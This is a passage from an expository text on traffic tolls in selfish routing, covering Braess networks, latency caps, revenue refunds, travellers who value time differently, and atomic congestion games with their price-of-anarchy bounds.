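Tolls can be much more powerful than closures when latencies are not affine. Suppose two units of traffic use a network shaped like Braess's, with these latencies:

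- The edges s→v and w→t take no time until they carry 1½ units, then climb to 1 hour at 2 units.
- The edges v→t and s→w take 1 hour up to half a unit and 2 hours once they carry slightly more.
- The middle edge takes no time.

Without tolls, everyone uses the middle route, which takes 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 hours. Closing the middle edge puts one unit of traffic on each outer route, which overloads v→t and s→w, so every trip still takes 2 hours. Closing any other edge does not help either. A toll of 1 on the middle edge reduces its traffic to one unit and puts half a unit on each outer route. The edges s→v and w→t then carry 1½ units each and take no time, so each traveller's time and toll add up to 1.

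Cole and colleagues extend this pattern to networks with n nodes, in which tolls cut the cost of a trip by a factor of n/2 (rounded down) and closures achieve nothing. No tolls can cut the cost by a larger factor, whatever the latencies. To prove this, they list the nodes by travel time from the origin in the untolled equilibrium. From any point in the list, they find a chain of edges that leads at least two places further on and whose edges all carry at least as much traffic after the tolls as before. Crossing the chain without tolls therefore took no longer than its travel time plus tolls now, which is at most the cost of a whole trip with tolls. At most n/2 such chains (rounded down) are needed to reach the destination, so the untolled trip took at most that many times the cost of a trip with tolls.

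Finding good tolls is computationally hard even with affine latencies. Setting no tolls gives a cost within a factor of 4/3 of the best possible, and Cole and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor unless P = NP. They use a Braess network to encode the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a directed graph has two paths that share no node, each between its own given pair of nodes. If the paths exist, tolls can keep traffic on them so that every trip costs 3/2. Otherwise, every trip costs at least 2 under any tolls. An algorithm that guaranteed a factor smaller than 4/3 could therefore determine whether the paths exist.

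### Raising the cost of a road without knowing the demand

Speed limits and gates at motorway entrances influence route choice by delaying travellers, and nobody can refund the lost time. Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga model these measures as increases in the latency functions, which the planner must choose before knowing how much traffic will come. They divide the total latency at equilibrium under the raised functions by the least total latency under the original ones, and look for the increases that minimise the largest value of this ratio over all levels of demand.

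Since continuous increases do not help on parallel links, the planner has to make the cost jump. A flow is then an equilibrium if no traveller would gain by switching, counting any jump the switch would cause. On Pigou's roads, suppose the narrow link keeps its latency x up to half a unit of traffic and has infinite latency beyond that, as if a gate closed. At any demand, traffic fills the narrow link up to ½ and the rest takes the wide link, which is the optimal flow, and nobody bears any extra cost. The flow-varying toll x produces the same traffic, but at demands below ½ it doubles everyone's cost without changing anyone's route.

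A cap can do harm when the second link is also congestible. Suppose the latencies are x and 1 + x/4, and the planner caps the first link at ½:

| Demand | Least total latency | Equilibrium without the cap | Equilibrium with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 27.8 | 28.0 | 32.3 |

The cap removes nearly all of the waste at a demand of 1, but at a demand of 10 it forces too much traffic onto the second link. If the planner caps the first link only when its latency rises more than four times as steeply as the second's, the ratio is at most 5/4 on two affine links. The planner can do better by raising the latency to a finite level over a middle range of traffic and restoring the original latency above that range. A speed limit that applies only in that range would do this. Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga prove that the best achievable ratio is between 1.191 and 1.192,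 compared with 4/3 without intervention. Caps also bring the ratio below 4/3 for any fixed number of parallel links. *An Improved Tax Scheme for Selfish Routing* (Wang, Yeh and Chen, 2016) gives a ratio of 1.281 for larger sets of links that fall into groups, where links are similar within a group and very different across groups.

In *Improving the Price of Anarchy via Predictions in Parallel-Link Networks*, Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues (2025) use a forecast of demand to decide when to raise latencies. They leave each link's latency unchanged up to the traffic it should carry under the forecast, and beyond that point raise it at least to the longest latency on any link in use. If the forecast is right, the equilibrium is optimal and nobody faces any added latency. If it is wrong, total latency with affine latency functions is at most twice the optimum, and no scheme that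 is optimal under a correct forecast can guarantee less.

A small forecasting error can double total latency in a network of two links with latencies x and 1 + 100x. If the planner expects slightly more than half a unit of traffic, the optimal flow puts about ½ on the first link and hardly any on the second. The planner therefore makes the first link's latency jump from about ½ to about 1 just above half a unit. If slightly more traffic arrives than forecast, the second link's latency rises too steeply for it to take the extra drivers. They join the first link and trigger the jump for everyone, so total latency is about ½ instead of ¼.

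On general networks the guarantees are weaker. *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues, 2026) considers polynomial latencies of degree d and lets the planner choose a number β between 1 and d + 1 according to their confidence in the forecast. The best equilibrium then has a cost of at most (d + 1)/β times the optimum if the forecast is right, and at most β(d + 1) times the optimum if it is wrong. Other equilibria may have different costs, because jumps can create several equilibria. If the planner requires every equilibrium to be optimal under a correct forecast, no bound holds when the forecast is wrong.

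### Who loses from a toll

A toll does not affect everyone equally. Zettel and Carll, in *The Basic Theory of Efficiency Tolls*, distinguish the drivers who pay it, those who leave the road because of it, and those who were already using the alternatives, which become more crowded. In the example with latencies x + 1 and 2x, a toll of ½ on the second link alone produces the optimal flow. Drivers who were already on the first link pay nothing, but their journey lengthens from 80 minutes to 90.

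The drivers who pay can lose too. In one of Zettel and Carll's examples, a congested road takes 20 minutes and the alternative takes 30. A toll of 30 cents diverts enough drivers to cut the time on the first road to 15 minutes. That road is now 15 minutes faster than the alternative, so drivers will pay the toll if they value their time at 2 cents a minute or more. But they save only 5 minutes compared with before the toll, so they are better off only if they value their time at more than 6 cents a minute.

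Zettel and Carll doubt the usual answer that the toll only transfers money and so costs society nothing. They point out that this reasoning leads to the highest charges where drivers have the fewest alternatives. If all the traffic must use a single road, the marginal-cost toll changes nobody's behaviour and saves no time, so the whole payment is a transfer. They also observe that a planner could compensate the drivers who leave the tolled road, and that the toll could then be lower because the compensation would also encourage them to leave. On Pigou's roads, for example, a charge and subsidy of ¼ balance the budget and leave everyone with a cost of ¾.

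### Refunds that leave nobody worse off

If all travellers have the same origin and destination, refunding the toll revenue equally makes everyone better off whenever the tolls reduce total travel time, even if travellers value time differently. Let t be the average journey time with tolls, and let m be the average toll paid. Someone who values an hour at v chooses the route with the smallest sum of v times its latency and its tolls. This sum is at most its average over the routes people take, which is v · t + m. The refund gives each traveller m, so this person bears at most v · t. Before the tolls, they bore v times the common journey time of the Nash flow, which is longer than t if the tolls reduce total travel time.

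Liu, Guo and Yang (2009), in *Pareto-improving and revenue-neutral congestion pricing schemes in two-mode traffic networks*, credit this result for parallel routes to Eliasson (2001). They study a highway beside a public transport line and build the refund into the prices, with a toll on driving that exactly funds a subsidy for public transport.

Suppose commuters can drive on a highway, which takes x hours when a fraction x of them use it, or take a bus that always takes 1¼ hours. Apart from any toll, the two cost the same. The values commuters place on an hour are spread evenly from $0 to $2. Without a toll, everyone drives and takes an hour. A 75-cent toll moves the half who value an hour at less than $1 to the bus. Without refunds, only the quarter who value an hour above $1.50 gain. The commuter who values an hour at $1 is indifferent between the two options after the toll and loses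 most, 25 cents. Liu and colleagues show that the indifferent traveller always loses most or gains least. The revenue is 37.5 cents per commuter, so an equal refund leaves everyone at least 12.5 cents better off. A 37.5-cent toll on the highway and an equal subsidy on the bus have the same effect as the 75-cent toll with the refund.

The scheme assumes that the number of commuters is fixed, since a subsidised bus would otherwise attract extra trips.

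With several origins and destinations, an equal refund can leave some people worse off. In the earlier example with 30 travellers from A to B, 30 from B to C and 15 from A to C, the trips take 45, 45 and 90 minutes under selfish routing. Marginal-cost tolls raise the cost of these trips, including the toll, to 60, 60 and 120 minutes, and the revenue is worth 27 minutes per traveller. After an equal refund, the costs are 33, 33 and 93, so the 15 travellers from A to C lose 3 minutes each while everyone else gains 12. Refunding 32 minutes to each of these 15 travellers and 25¾ to each of the others would make everyone better off.

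*Pareto-improving congestion pricing and revenue refunding with multiple user classes* (Guo and Yang, 2010) shows when such refunds are possible. If a planner can set them separately for each class of traveller and each origin-destination pair, the planner can make everyone better off exactly when the tolls reduce total travel time weighted by its money value. Because the refunds return all the revenue, travellers as a group lose only the value of their travel time, and any reduction in that total can be shared among them. Since a planner can hardly observe what each person's time is worth, Guo and Yang also give a sufficient condition for refunds that depend only on origin and destination. Checking it requires only the average toll and average travel time for each pair.

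Making everyone better off need not reduce inequality, because richer travellers may gain more. An earlier theorem shows that, without refunds, any toll on travellers with the same origin and destination widens the gap in wealth. *When Efficiency meets Equity in Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding Schemes* (Jalota, Solovey and colleagues, 2021) sets out to counter this result. It counts travel time as lost income and proves that suitable refunds can leave every group better off without widening inequality, while lowering the total value of time spent. Among schemes that make no group worse off, one achieves both the lowest total cost and the least inequality. However, the planner must know each group's income, value of time, origin and destination.

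## What changes when travellers value time differently?

So far a toll has been worth the same number of minutes to everyone who pays it. Boyce and colleagues point out that Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's book already contains a few pages analysing tolls on two roads whose users value time differently.

Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2003), in *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, give each traveller a sensitivity α, which has nothing to do with the anarchy value. A traveller chooses the path P with the smallest

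ℓ_P(f) + α · τ_P,

where τ_P is the total toll on the path. Someone with α = ½ would spend half an hour to avoid a toll of 1, and someone with α = 2 would spend two hours. An hour is therefore worth 1/α in money, and the identical travellers of the earlier sections all have α = 1.

### The wrong toll on Pigou's roads

Suppose that three quarters of the traffic on Pigou's roads has α = ½ and one quarter has α = 2. For identical travellers with α = 1, the marginal-cost toll on the narrow link is ½. That toll feels like a full hour to travellers with α = 2, so they take the wide link. It feels like 15 minutes to the others, who all stay on the narrow link, where the trip takes ¾ of an hour. The total latency is 9/16 + 1/4 = 0.8125, compared with 0.75 at the optimum. A toll of 1 feels like half an hour to the less sensitive travellers, so some of them leave the narrow link until the trip there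 takes half an hour, which restores the even split.

The right toll here depends on the median traveller's sensitivity, not the average. The less sensitive half of travellers should stay on the narrow link, so the toll has to make the median traveller indifferent: ½ + α · τ = 1. If half of the travellers have α = ½ and the other half α = 2, any toll between ¼ and 1 produces the even split. If more than half ignore tolls (α = 0), no toll on the narrow link can produce it.

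Once travellers differ, the planner also has to decide what to minimise. Total latency counts everyone's hours equally. The alternative is to weight each traveller's time by its value to him, 1/α. In the example, a toll of 1 happens to achieve both aims. If we reverse the proportions, so that one quarter has α = ½ and three quarters have α = 2, the aims conflict:

| Toll on the narrow link | Traffic on it | Total latency | Money value of the time spent |
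|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |
| ¼ | ½ | 0.75 | 0.5625 |
| ½ | ¼ | 0.8125 | 0.5 |

The toll of ¼ gives the least total latency, while the toll of ½ reserves the narrow link for the travellers who value their time most. Choosing between them is partly political, since richer people will usually pay more to save an hour.

### Least total latency with one origin and destination

When travellers value time differently, marginal-cost tolls do not directly produce the flow with least total travel time. For a traveller to choose paths by marginal cost, the toll on edge e must feel to him like f_e · ℓ'_e(f_e) hours, so he must pay f_e · ℓ'_e(f_e)/α, where α is his sensitivity to tolls. Each type of traveller would then need a different toll on the same edge, and the toll collector would have to know everyone's type. Cole and colleagues prove that one fixed toll per edge is enough to make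 an optimal flow an equilibrium when all traffic has the same origin and destination and every traveller has some sensitivity to tolls. The latencies need only be continuous and nondecreasing.

Their proof starts with a well-behaved case: finitely many sensitivities, strictly increasing latencies, no directed cycles and an optimal flow f* that uses every edge. Any set of tolls then determines the edge flows g_e. The proof adjusts each toll according to whether its edge carries too much or too little:

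new τ_e = τ_e + g_e/f*_e − 1,

kept between zero and a high ceiling T. On Pigou's roads with the first population and a toll of ½, the narrow link carries ¾ instead of ½. The rule adds ½ and reaches the right toll of 1 in one step. Repeating the rule may not work so well elsewhere, but it is a continuous map from a closed box of tolls to itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some set of tolls unchanged.

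At those tolls, each edge carries the right amount of traffic, carries too much and has a toll of T, or carries too little and has no toll. Cole and colleagues rule out the last two cases by making T so large that differences in latency hardly affect anyone's choice. Suppose some edge carries too much, and divide the nodes into a source side and a destination side so that this edge crosses from the first to the second. Together, the crossing edges must carry at least as much traffic in the optimal flow as they do now, so another of them carries too little and has no toll. Repeating this with other divisions gives a series of toll-free edges that spans the overloaded one. Reaching the far end of the overloaded edge therefore costs at most ⅔ · T more in tolls than reaching its near end. But crossing the edge itself costs T, so nobody would use it, which contradicts the assumption that it carries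 too much.

Limiting arguments then remove the extra assumptions. With finitely many sensitivities, every equilibrium under these tolls is optimal. For a continuous range of sensitivities, Cole and colleagues could prove this only for networks of parallel links.

### Many origins, and tolls as multipliers

Two 2004 papers extended the theorem to any number of origins and destinations: *Tolls for heterogeneous selfish users in multicommodity networks and generalized congestion games* (Fleischer, Jain and Mahdian) and *Edge Pricing of Multicommodity Networks for Heterogeneous Selfish Users* (Karakostas and Kolliopoulos). Both use linear-programming duality, which also gives a way to compute the tolls.

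Group travellers with the same trip and the same sensitivity into a class i, with rate r_i and value of time v_i = 1/α_i. Take an optimal flow f*, freeze every latency at ℓ_e(f*_e), and treat f*_e as the capacity of edge e. Then assign the travellers to paths so as to minimise the money value of their time:

minimise Σ_i Σ_P v_i · ℓ_P(f*) · g^i_P,

where the path flows g^i_P of each class add up to r_i, none is negative, and the total traffic g_e on each edge is at most f*_e. The optimal flow meets these constraints, so the problem has a solution g. Each constraint has a multiplier, which we can call π_i for the rate of class i and τ_e ≥ 0 for the capacity of edge e. Duality guarantees multipliers such that

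v_i · ℓ_P(f*) + τ_P ≥ π_i for every path P of class i, with equality if g^i_P > 0.

Dividing by v_i turns the left side into ℓ_P(f*) + α_i · τ_P, the cost of path P to a traveller of class i. Each class therefore uses only its lowest-cost paths. The tolls are the multipliers on the edge capacities.

We still have to check that the real latencies under g match the frozen ones. No edge carries more traffic in g than in f*. If an edge carries less, its latency at traffic f*_e must be zero, since otherwise the total latency of g would be below the minimum. Its latency is then also zero with less traffic, so the real and frozen latencies agree.

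On Pigou's roads with the first population, the program has room for half a unit of travellers on each link, and the narrow link takes half an hour. The program fills the narrow link with travellers who value an hour at 2. A little more room there would save another such traveller half an hour, worth 1, so the multiplier is 1, which is also the toll that the median traveller required.

The proof uses the optimality of f* only to rule out a flow that has less traffic on some edge and no more on any other. It uses no derivatives and does not need x · ℓ(x) to be convex. Fleischer and colleagues therefore conclude that tolls can produce any flow for which no such alternative exists, including one that minimises the longest journey. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment* (2021) uses the same kind of linear program to show that, in a mixed population,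 tolls can produce each of a family of compromises between the Nash flow and the optimal flow.

The program also determines which class goes where. Cole and colleagues had given a linear program for finding tolls, but Fleischer and colleagues object that it requires this division to be known. Many divisions can produce the same edge flows, and tolls may support only one of them. On Pigou's roads, the even split could have all the travellers with α = 2 on the narrow link, but no toll would sustain that division. A toll high enough to keep some of the less sensitive travellers on the wide link would drive the more sensitive travellers off the narrow link.

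This difficulty also appears when traffic moves through the network over time. *Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows* (2026) shows that tolls can sustain some ways of dividing travellers among routes but not others, even when these divisions produce the same traffic on every edge at every moment. Tolls may also have to jump. In one example, no continuous toll works, because the toll has to balance the routes for one class until a certain moment and for a class with a different value of time after it.

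Fleischer and colleagues give an upper bound on the tolls that grows exponentially with the size of the network but does not depend on the number of classes, which lets them extend the theorem to a continuous range of sensitivities. *Edge Pricing of Multicommodity Networks for Selfish Users with Elastic Demands* extends the theorem to the case where the number of travellers depends on the cost of the trip.

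### How much the tolls cost

The tolls that produce the optimal flow can be worth far more than the time travellers spend on the road. On Pigou's roads with latency x^100 on the narrow link, the average trip at the optimum takes just over three minutes, but the toll needed on that link is worth 59 minutes if everyone has α = 1. The tolls paid are then worth about 17 times the total travel time.

Cole and colleagues ask for which populations this cannot happen, assuming that nobody refunds the tolls. Line the travellers up by sensitivity, so that α(a) rises as a goes from 0 to 1. Suppose the narrow link takes almost no time until it carries a share z of the traffic and then slows abruptly to an hour. To hold the traffic there at z, the planner needs a toll of about 1/α(z). The travellers who pay it bear a cost equivalent to (1/α(z)) · ∫₀^z α(a) da hours, while the total latency is about 1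 − z. For the sum of time and tolls to be at most ρ times the total latency, we need

∫₀^z α(a) da ≤ (ρ − 1) · α(z) · (1 − z)

for every z between 0 and 1. Cole and colleagues prove that this condition, which two links are enough to make necessary, is also sufficient in every network with one origin and destination.

If everyone has α = 1, the condition is z ≤ (ρ − 1)(1 − z), which fails for any ρ when z is close enough to 1. It also fails whenever sensitivities have an upper limit. With α(a) = 1/(1 − a)², it holds for ρ = 2. Tolls are therefore guaranteed to stay low only if the population includes people so averse to paying that a tiny charge changes their route.

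### Weighting time by its value

If the planner minimises the money value of time instead, a marginal-cost formula returns. Let V_e be the sum of the values of time of everyone on edge e. The quantity to minimise is

W = Σ_e V_e · ℓ_e(f_e).

A traveller with value of time v who joins edge e raises W at the rate v · ℓ_e(f_e) + V_e · ℓ'_e(f_e). The first term is the value of his own time, which he already considers. The second is the delay he causes each traveller on e, multiplied by the sum of their values of time, V_e, and it does not depend on his own value of time. One toll per edge, V_e · ℓ'_e(f_e), therefore makes every type of traveller account for the full marginal cost of joining it, so a flow that minimises W is an equilibrium. In the reversed population on Pigou's roads, the quarter of the traffic on the narrow link has V = ¼ · 2 = ½ and the link's latency function has slope 1, which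 gives the toll of ½ in the table.

According to Boyce and colleagues, Dafermos described tolls for networks with several classes of traveller in 1973. Fleischer and colleagues credit Dial with showing that weighted marginal-cost tolls minimise weighted travel time for any number of origins and destinations.

The converse is less certain than for identical travellers, because W need not be convex even when every latency is affine. *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (Fujishima, 2025) gives an example with two identical roads, each taking x hours at traffic x. Half of the travellers value an hour at ½ and half at 1½. Without tolls the traffic splits evenly and W is 0.5. The planner can lower W to about 0.479 by making one road an express road that carries 5/12 of the traffic, all of it people with the higher value of time. Total latency then rises from 0.5 to about 0.514.

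Suppose the planner charges V_e · ℓ'_e, evaluated at the current traffic, and both roads carry the same mix of travellers. Both roads then have the same latency and the same toll, so nobody has a reason to move, and the traffic is at an equilibrium that is not optimal. Small imbalances usually move the traffic away from this equilibrium, but some starting points lead to it. A fixed extra toll of ¼ on one road makes the optimal flow the only equilibrium.

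A planner who only counts cars cannot observe V_e. Fujishima proposes that the planner work out the optimal flow from the known distribution of values of time, then set tolls as if each road always carried the mix of travellers it would have at that flow. In the example, the toll is 1.5x on the express road and about 0.64x on the other. These tolls are incorrect while traffic is adjusting but correct once it reaches the optimum. Fujishima proves that they lead to the chosen optimum for two classes on two such roads, when travellers gradually imitate those who do better. The question remains open for larger networks.

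### When the planner does not know the sensitivities

Each of these tolls requires the planner to know how sensitivities are distributed. Brown and Marden suppose that he knows only that they lie between α_L and α_H. He charges κ · x · ℓ'(x) on every edge, a marginal-cost toll scaled by a single factor κ, and he aims for the least total latency. Their results cover parallel links with affine latencies where every link carries some traffic without tolls. If the untolled flow is not already optimal, any κ above zero reduces total latency, whatever the mix of sensitivities. The factor with the best worst-case guarantee is

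κ = 1/√(α_L · α_H).

Most of the proof consists of showing that, at this κ, a mixed population never does worse than a uniform one at an end of the range. For a uniform population with sensitivity α, an edge costs

ax + b + κα · ax = (1 + κα) · (ax + b/(1 + κα)),

so people behave as if each constant b were divided by 1 + κα. Without a toll the divisor is 1. When κα = 1 it is 2, and the flow is optimal, because ax + b/2 is half the marginal cost. In between and beyond, the edge flows move along a straight line, and total latency is quadratic along it. The share of the original waste that remains is therefore

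((1 − κα)/(1 + κα))².

This is the same for κα = ½ as for κα = 2, so the best κ is the one that makes the toll too weak for the least sensitive travellers by the same factor as it is too strong for the most sensitive. Since the waste without tolls is at most a third of the optimum, the guarantees are:

| α_H divided by α_L | Waste removed, at least | Total latency relative to the optimum, at most |
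|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 4 | 89% | 1.037 |
| 10 | 73% | 1.090 |
| 100 | 33% | 1.223 |

The first population on Pigou's roads has sensitivities ½ and 2, so κ = 1 and the toll is x. Two thirds of the traffic then takes the narrow link, and the total latency is 7/9, or 1.037 times the optimum. Under the fixed toll of ½, the total latency was 0.8125. If everyone had α = 2, the fixed toll would empty the narrow link and save no time, while the toll of x would again give a total latency of 7/9.

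Without the requirement that every link be in use, tolls can increase total latency. Suppose the wide link takes two hours instead of one. Putting everyone on the narrow link is then optimal, with a total latency of 1. A toll of x drives the quarter of travellers with α = 2 to the wide link, which raises the total latency to 1.0625. Brown and Marden suggest closing such a road with a very large toll, but the planner must know that the road is useless, and an edge's own latency function is not enough to determine that.

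Larger tolls can do better. Brown and Marden (2024), in *Optimal Mechanisms for Robust Coordination in Congestion Games*, show that in principle taxes can bring selfish traffic arbitrarily close to the optimal flow despite such uncertainty. One way this could work is to charge k times the whole marginal cost ℓ*, not only the externality term. A traveller then minimises ℓ_P + αk · ℓ*_P, and if k is large enough the second term outweighs the first for anyone who cares about money at all. With k = 10 on Pigou's roads, the first population puts 6/11 of the traffic on the narrow link, for a total latency of 0.752. But each traveller pays a toll of 10 or more for a trip of at most an hour, and people who could stay at home would do so.

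*The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Tolls in Congestion Games* (2021) shows that subsidies are less robust than tolls when sensitivities are uncertain. For travellers with α = 1, a subsidy of ½ on the wide link works as well as a toll of x on the narrow one. If everyone has α = 2, they value the subsidy at an hour, so nobody takes the narrow link and the total latency is 1, compared with 7/9 under the toll.

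### How much a wrong toll costs

In recent work, Fudenberg and He bound the extra latency caused by errors in the tolls, assuming affine latencies and one unit of traffic. If the planner charges fixed tolls χ instead of the marginal-cost tolls χ*, the long-run total latency of very patient travellers exceeds the optimum by at most twice the largest error in the toll on any route.

For a Nash flow, the bound follows in two steps. With affine latencies, the excess of any flow g over the optimum is exactly

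C(g) − C(f*) = Σ_e (ℓ_e(g_e) + χ*_e) · (g_e − f*_e).

If g is an equilibrium under χ, the frozen-cost inequality says that the same sum with χ in place of χ* is at most zero. Subtracting it gives

C(g) − C(f*) ≤ Σ_P (χ*_P − χ_P) · (g_P − f*_P).

The absolute values of the differences g_P − f*_P add up to at most 2, which gives the bound. The bound can be much larger than the true excess. On Pigou's roads with α = 1, a toll that is ¼ too low puts ¼ too much traffic on the narrow link. The sum is then ¼ · ¼ = 1/16, which is the true excess, while the bound is ½.

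The argument also covers travellers who differ in their sensitivity to tolls. Someone with sensitivity α responds to a toll of χ_P as if it were α · χ_P, so the relevant error is the gap between α · χ_P and χ*_P. Misjudging how people value time therefore does the same kind of harm as setting the wrong toll.

Paul and colleagues prove a bound that depends on how steeply latencies rise. In the simplest case, the excess grows with the square of the toll error, as it does on Pigou's roads, so small errors cause very little excess. On roads whose latency hardly changes with traffic, the same error can move many more drivers, and the bound weakens. In *Robustness of Incentive Mechanisms Against System Misspecification in Congestion Games*, Chiu and Ferguson (2025) study tolls that a planner designs from a faulty model of the roads for a finite number of travellers, where each one's own effect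 on congestion also matters.

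## What changes when there are only finitely many travellers?

The equivalence assumes that each traveller is too small to affect latency. But a driver does affect it on a side street with room for only a few cars, and so does a computing job choosing among machines, since one more job can double the wait. An atomic game models such cases. Each of n travellers picks one path and counts as one unit of traffic. If k of them use edge e, each takes ℓ_e(k) to cross it, and the total latency is the sum of k · ℓ_e(k) over the edges.

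An assignment of travellers to paths is a Nash equilibrium if no traveller can lower his latency by changing only his own path. With finitely many travellers, each has to count his own effect, because an edge that k others use has latency ℓ(k + 1) once he joins.

### The marginal cost of one traveller

The k-th traveller on an edge raises its total latency by

kℓ(k) − (k − 1)ℓ(k − 1) = ℓ(k) + (k − 1)(ℓ(k) − ℓ(k − 1)).

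The first term on the right is his own travel time. The second is the delay he causes the other k − 1 travellers, which is the marginal-cost toll in an atomic game. If the latency is k², for example, a third traveller raises the total travel time from 8 to 27. Of this increase of 19, 9 is his own travel time and 10 is the delay to the other two, 5 each.

For an affine latency ak + b, the toll is a(k − 1), slightly less than the nonatomic toll of ak, because a traveller does not pay for delaying himself. So a traveller alone on an edge pays no toll.

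### Rosenthal's potential

In 1973 the economist Robert Rosenthal showed that atomic games have a potential too:

Φ = Σ_e (ℓ_e(1) + ℓ_e(2) + … + ℓ_e(k_e)).

When a traveller leaves an edge with k people on it, the potential loses the term ℓ(k), which was his latency there. When he joins an edge that k others use, the potential gains the term ℓ(k + 1), which is his latency on the new edge. A switch therefore changes the potential by exactly the change in the traveller's own latency. If travellers keep switching to paths with lower latency, one at a time, the potential keeps falling. There are only finitely many assignments of travellers to paths, so the switching must stop, and it can stop only at a Nash equilibrium.

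With marginal-cost tolls, the sum for an edge becomes

[ℓ(1) − 0] + [2ℓ(2) − ℓ(1)] + … + [kℓ(k) − (k − 1)ℓ(k − 1)] = kℓ(k),

since everything but the last product cancels. The potential of the tolled game is thus the total latency, as in the nonatomic game. An assignment with the least total latency minimises the potential, so no traveller can gain by leaving it. Meir and Parkes, in *When are Marginal Congestion Tolls Optimal?*, state this result and credit it to Sandholm and to an unpublished report by Singh from 2008. It requires no convexity.

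With finitely many travellers, a Nash equilibrium of the modified game need not have the least total travel time. In the nonatomic game, convexity guaranteed that a flow was optimal if no small shift of traffic could improve it, but this argument doesn't apply when each traveller must move a whole unit of traffic.

### Two travellers on detours

Suppose edges a and b both have latency x. Traveller 1 can take a, or b plus a detour of length 2. Traveller 2 can take b, or a plus a detour of length 2. An edge with two travellers has a latency of 2 and a marginal-cost toll of 1.

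| Traveller 1 | Traveller 2 | Costs without tolls | Costs with tolls | Total latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Direct | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Direct | Detour | 2 and 4 | 3 and 5 | 6 |
| Detour | Direct | 4 and 2 | 5 and 3 | 6 |
| Detour | Detour | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 6 |

Without tolls, the direct routes are the only equilibrium. If both travellers are on detours, either can cut his cost from 3 to 2 by switching. With tolls, a traveller who switches alone shares an edge with the other, so his latency of 2 plus a toll of 1 equals the 3 he had on the detour. The pair of detours is therefore also an equilibrium, with three times the least total latency. Each traveller on a detour has his edge to himself and pays no toll, but the toll he would pay after switching cancels the time he would save.

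Suppose traveller 1 could send a share δ of himself along his direct route while traveller 2 stayed on the detour. The total latency would be 6 − 2δ + 2δ², which is below 6 for any δ strictly between 0 and 1 and lowest at δ = 1/2, where it is 5.5. At δ = 1 the total is 6 again, because the δ² term cancels the whole reduction. That term was negligible in the derivation of marginal cost for small travellers.

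Bad equilibria also occur on parallel links when some travellers are barred from some of the links. In an example from Meir and Parkes, link a always has latency 2, and links b and c have latency x. Traveller 1 may use a or b, traveller 2 may use b or c, and traveller 3 must use c. The best assignment puts each traveller on a separate link, for a total of 4. But if traveller 1 is on b and the others share c, the total is 5 and nobody gains by moving. Traveller 1 already has a latency of 1, and traveller 2 would have to share a link on b as well. Marginal-cost tolls do not help, because traveller 2 would pay the same toll on b as on c, and traveller 1, who is alone on b, pays none.

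### Worse than no toll

For affine latencies, no equilibrium under marginal-cost tolls can be worse than three times the optimum. Let u be the number of travellers on an edge at some equilibrium N and v the number in an optimal assignment O. Suppose first that every edge has latency x. Its marginal cost is 2u − 1 for those who use it at equilibrium, and at most 2u + 1 for anyone who switches to it alone. No traveller gains by switching to his path in O, so adding up over all travellers gives

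Σ u(2u − 1) ≤ Σ v(2u + 1),

where the sums run over the edges. The total latency at equilibrium is Σ u², so

C(N) ≤ Σ [u² + v(2u + 1) − u(2u − 1)] = Σ [v² + (u + v) − (u − v)²].

Since u and v are whole numbers, u − v ≤ (u − v)² and v ≤ v², so u + v = (u − v) + 2v ≤ (u − v)² + 2v². Each bracket is therefore at most 3v², which gives C(N) ≤ 3C(O). The bound still holds with a coefficient a, which multiplies every term on its edge, and with a constant b, which adds bv to both the bracket and the optimal cost.

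The price of anarchy under marginal-cost tolls is therefore exactly 3. Without tolls it is 2.5, compared with 4/3 in the nonatomic game. Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, prove both the figure of 3 and a similar result for latencies of higher degree. They use a general version of this argument. Let F(k) be the cost of an edge, including any toll, when k travellers use it. They look for the largest number ρ for which some ν ≥ 0 satisfies

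v · ℓ(v) − ρ · u · ℓ(u) + ν · (u · F(u) − v · F(u + 1)) ≥ 0

for all whole numbers u and v. At an equilibrium, the part in brackets adds up to at most zero over the edges, so the optimal total is at least ρ times the equilibrium total. Finding ρ is a linear program, and Paccagnan and colleagues show that some game attains the ratio 1/ρ, or comes as close to it as we like. The proof for affine latencies is the case ρ = ν = 1/3.

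To design tolls, they treat the costs F(1), F(2) and so on as unknowns too. After a change of scale the constraints are still linear, so one program yields both the best tolls and their price of anarchy. The tolls are local, meaning that the toll on an edge depends only on that edge's latency function and traffic. Global tolls may also depend on the rest of the network and on everyone's trips. For polynomial latencies with nonnegative coefficients, the prices of anarchy are:

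| Highest degree | No toll | Marginal-cost toll | Best constant local toll | Best local toll | Global toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.15 | 2.012 | 2 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.33 | 5.10 | 5 |
| 3 | 41.54 | 57.36 | 18.36 | 15.55 | 15 |
| 4 | 267.64 | 391.00 | 89.41 | 55.45 | 52 |
| 5 | 1,513.57 | 2,124.21 | 469.74 | 220.40 | 203 |
| 6 | 12,345 | 21,337 | 3,326 | 968 | 877 |

At every degree, the price of anarchy is worse with marginal-cost tolls than with no tolls. But each entry is a worst case over all networks, and different tolls have different worst networks, so marginal-cost tolls can still be the right choice on a particular network. Suppose ten drivers use Pigou's two roads, and the narrow road takes k/10 of an hour when k of them are on it. Without tolls, all ten may take the narrow road, for a total of 10 hours. With marginal-cost tolls, a sixth driver on the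 narrow road would face a travel time plus toll of 1.1 hours, compared with one hour on the other road. Exactly five therefore take the narrow road, and the total is 7.5 hours, the optimum. Meir and Parkes note that the tolled equilibrium is always optimal on parallel links that are open to everyone.

### Many travellers on a fixed network

The figure of 3 seems to contradict the theorem that marginal-cost tolls are optimal for nonatomic traffic, which is supposed to approximate a very large atomic game. For affine latencies, the inequality that gave the factor of 3 also resolves the conflict. Fix the network and let each of n travellers contribute 1/n to the traffic, so that an edge with k travellers takes a · k/n + b. The inequality then gives

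C(N) ≤ C(O) + Σ (a/n) · (u + v) ≤ C(O) + 2 · Σ a,

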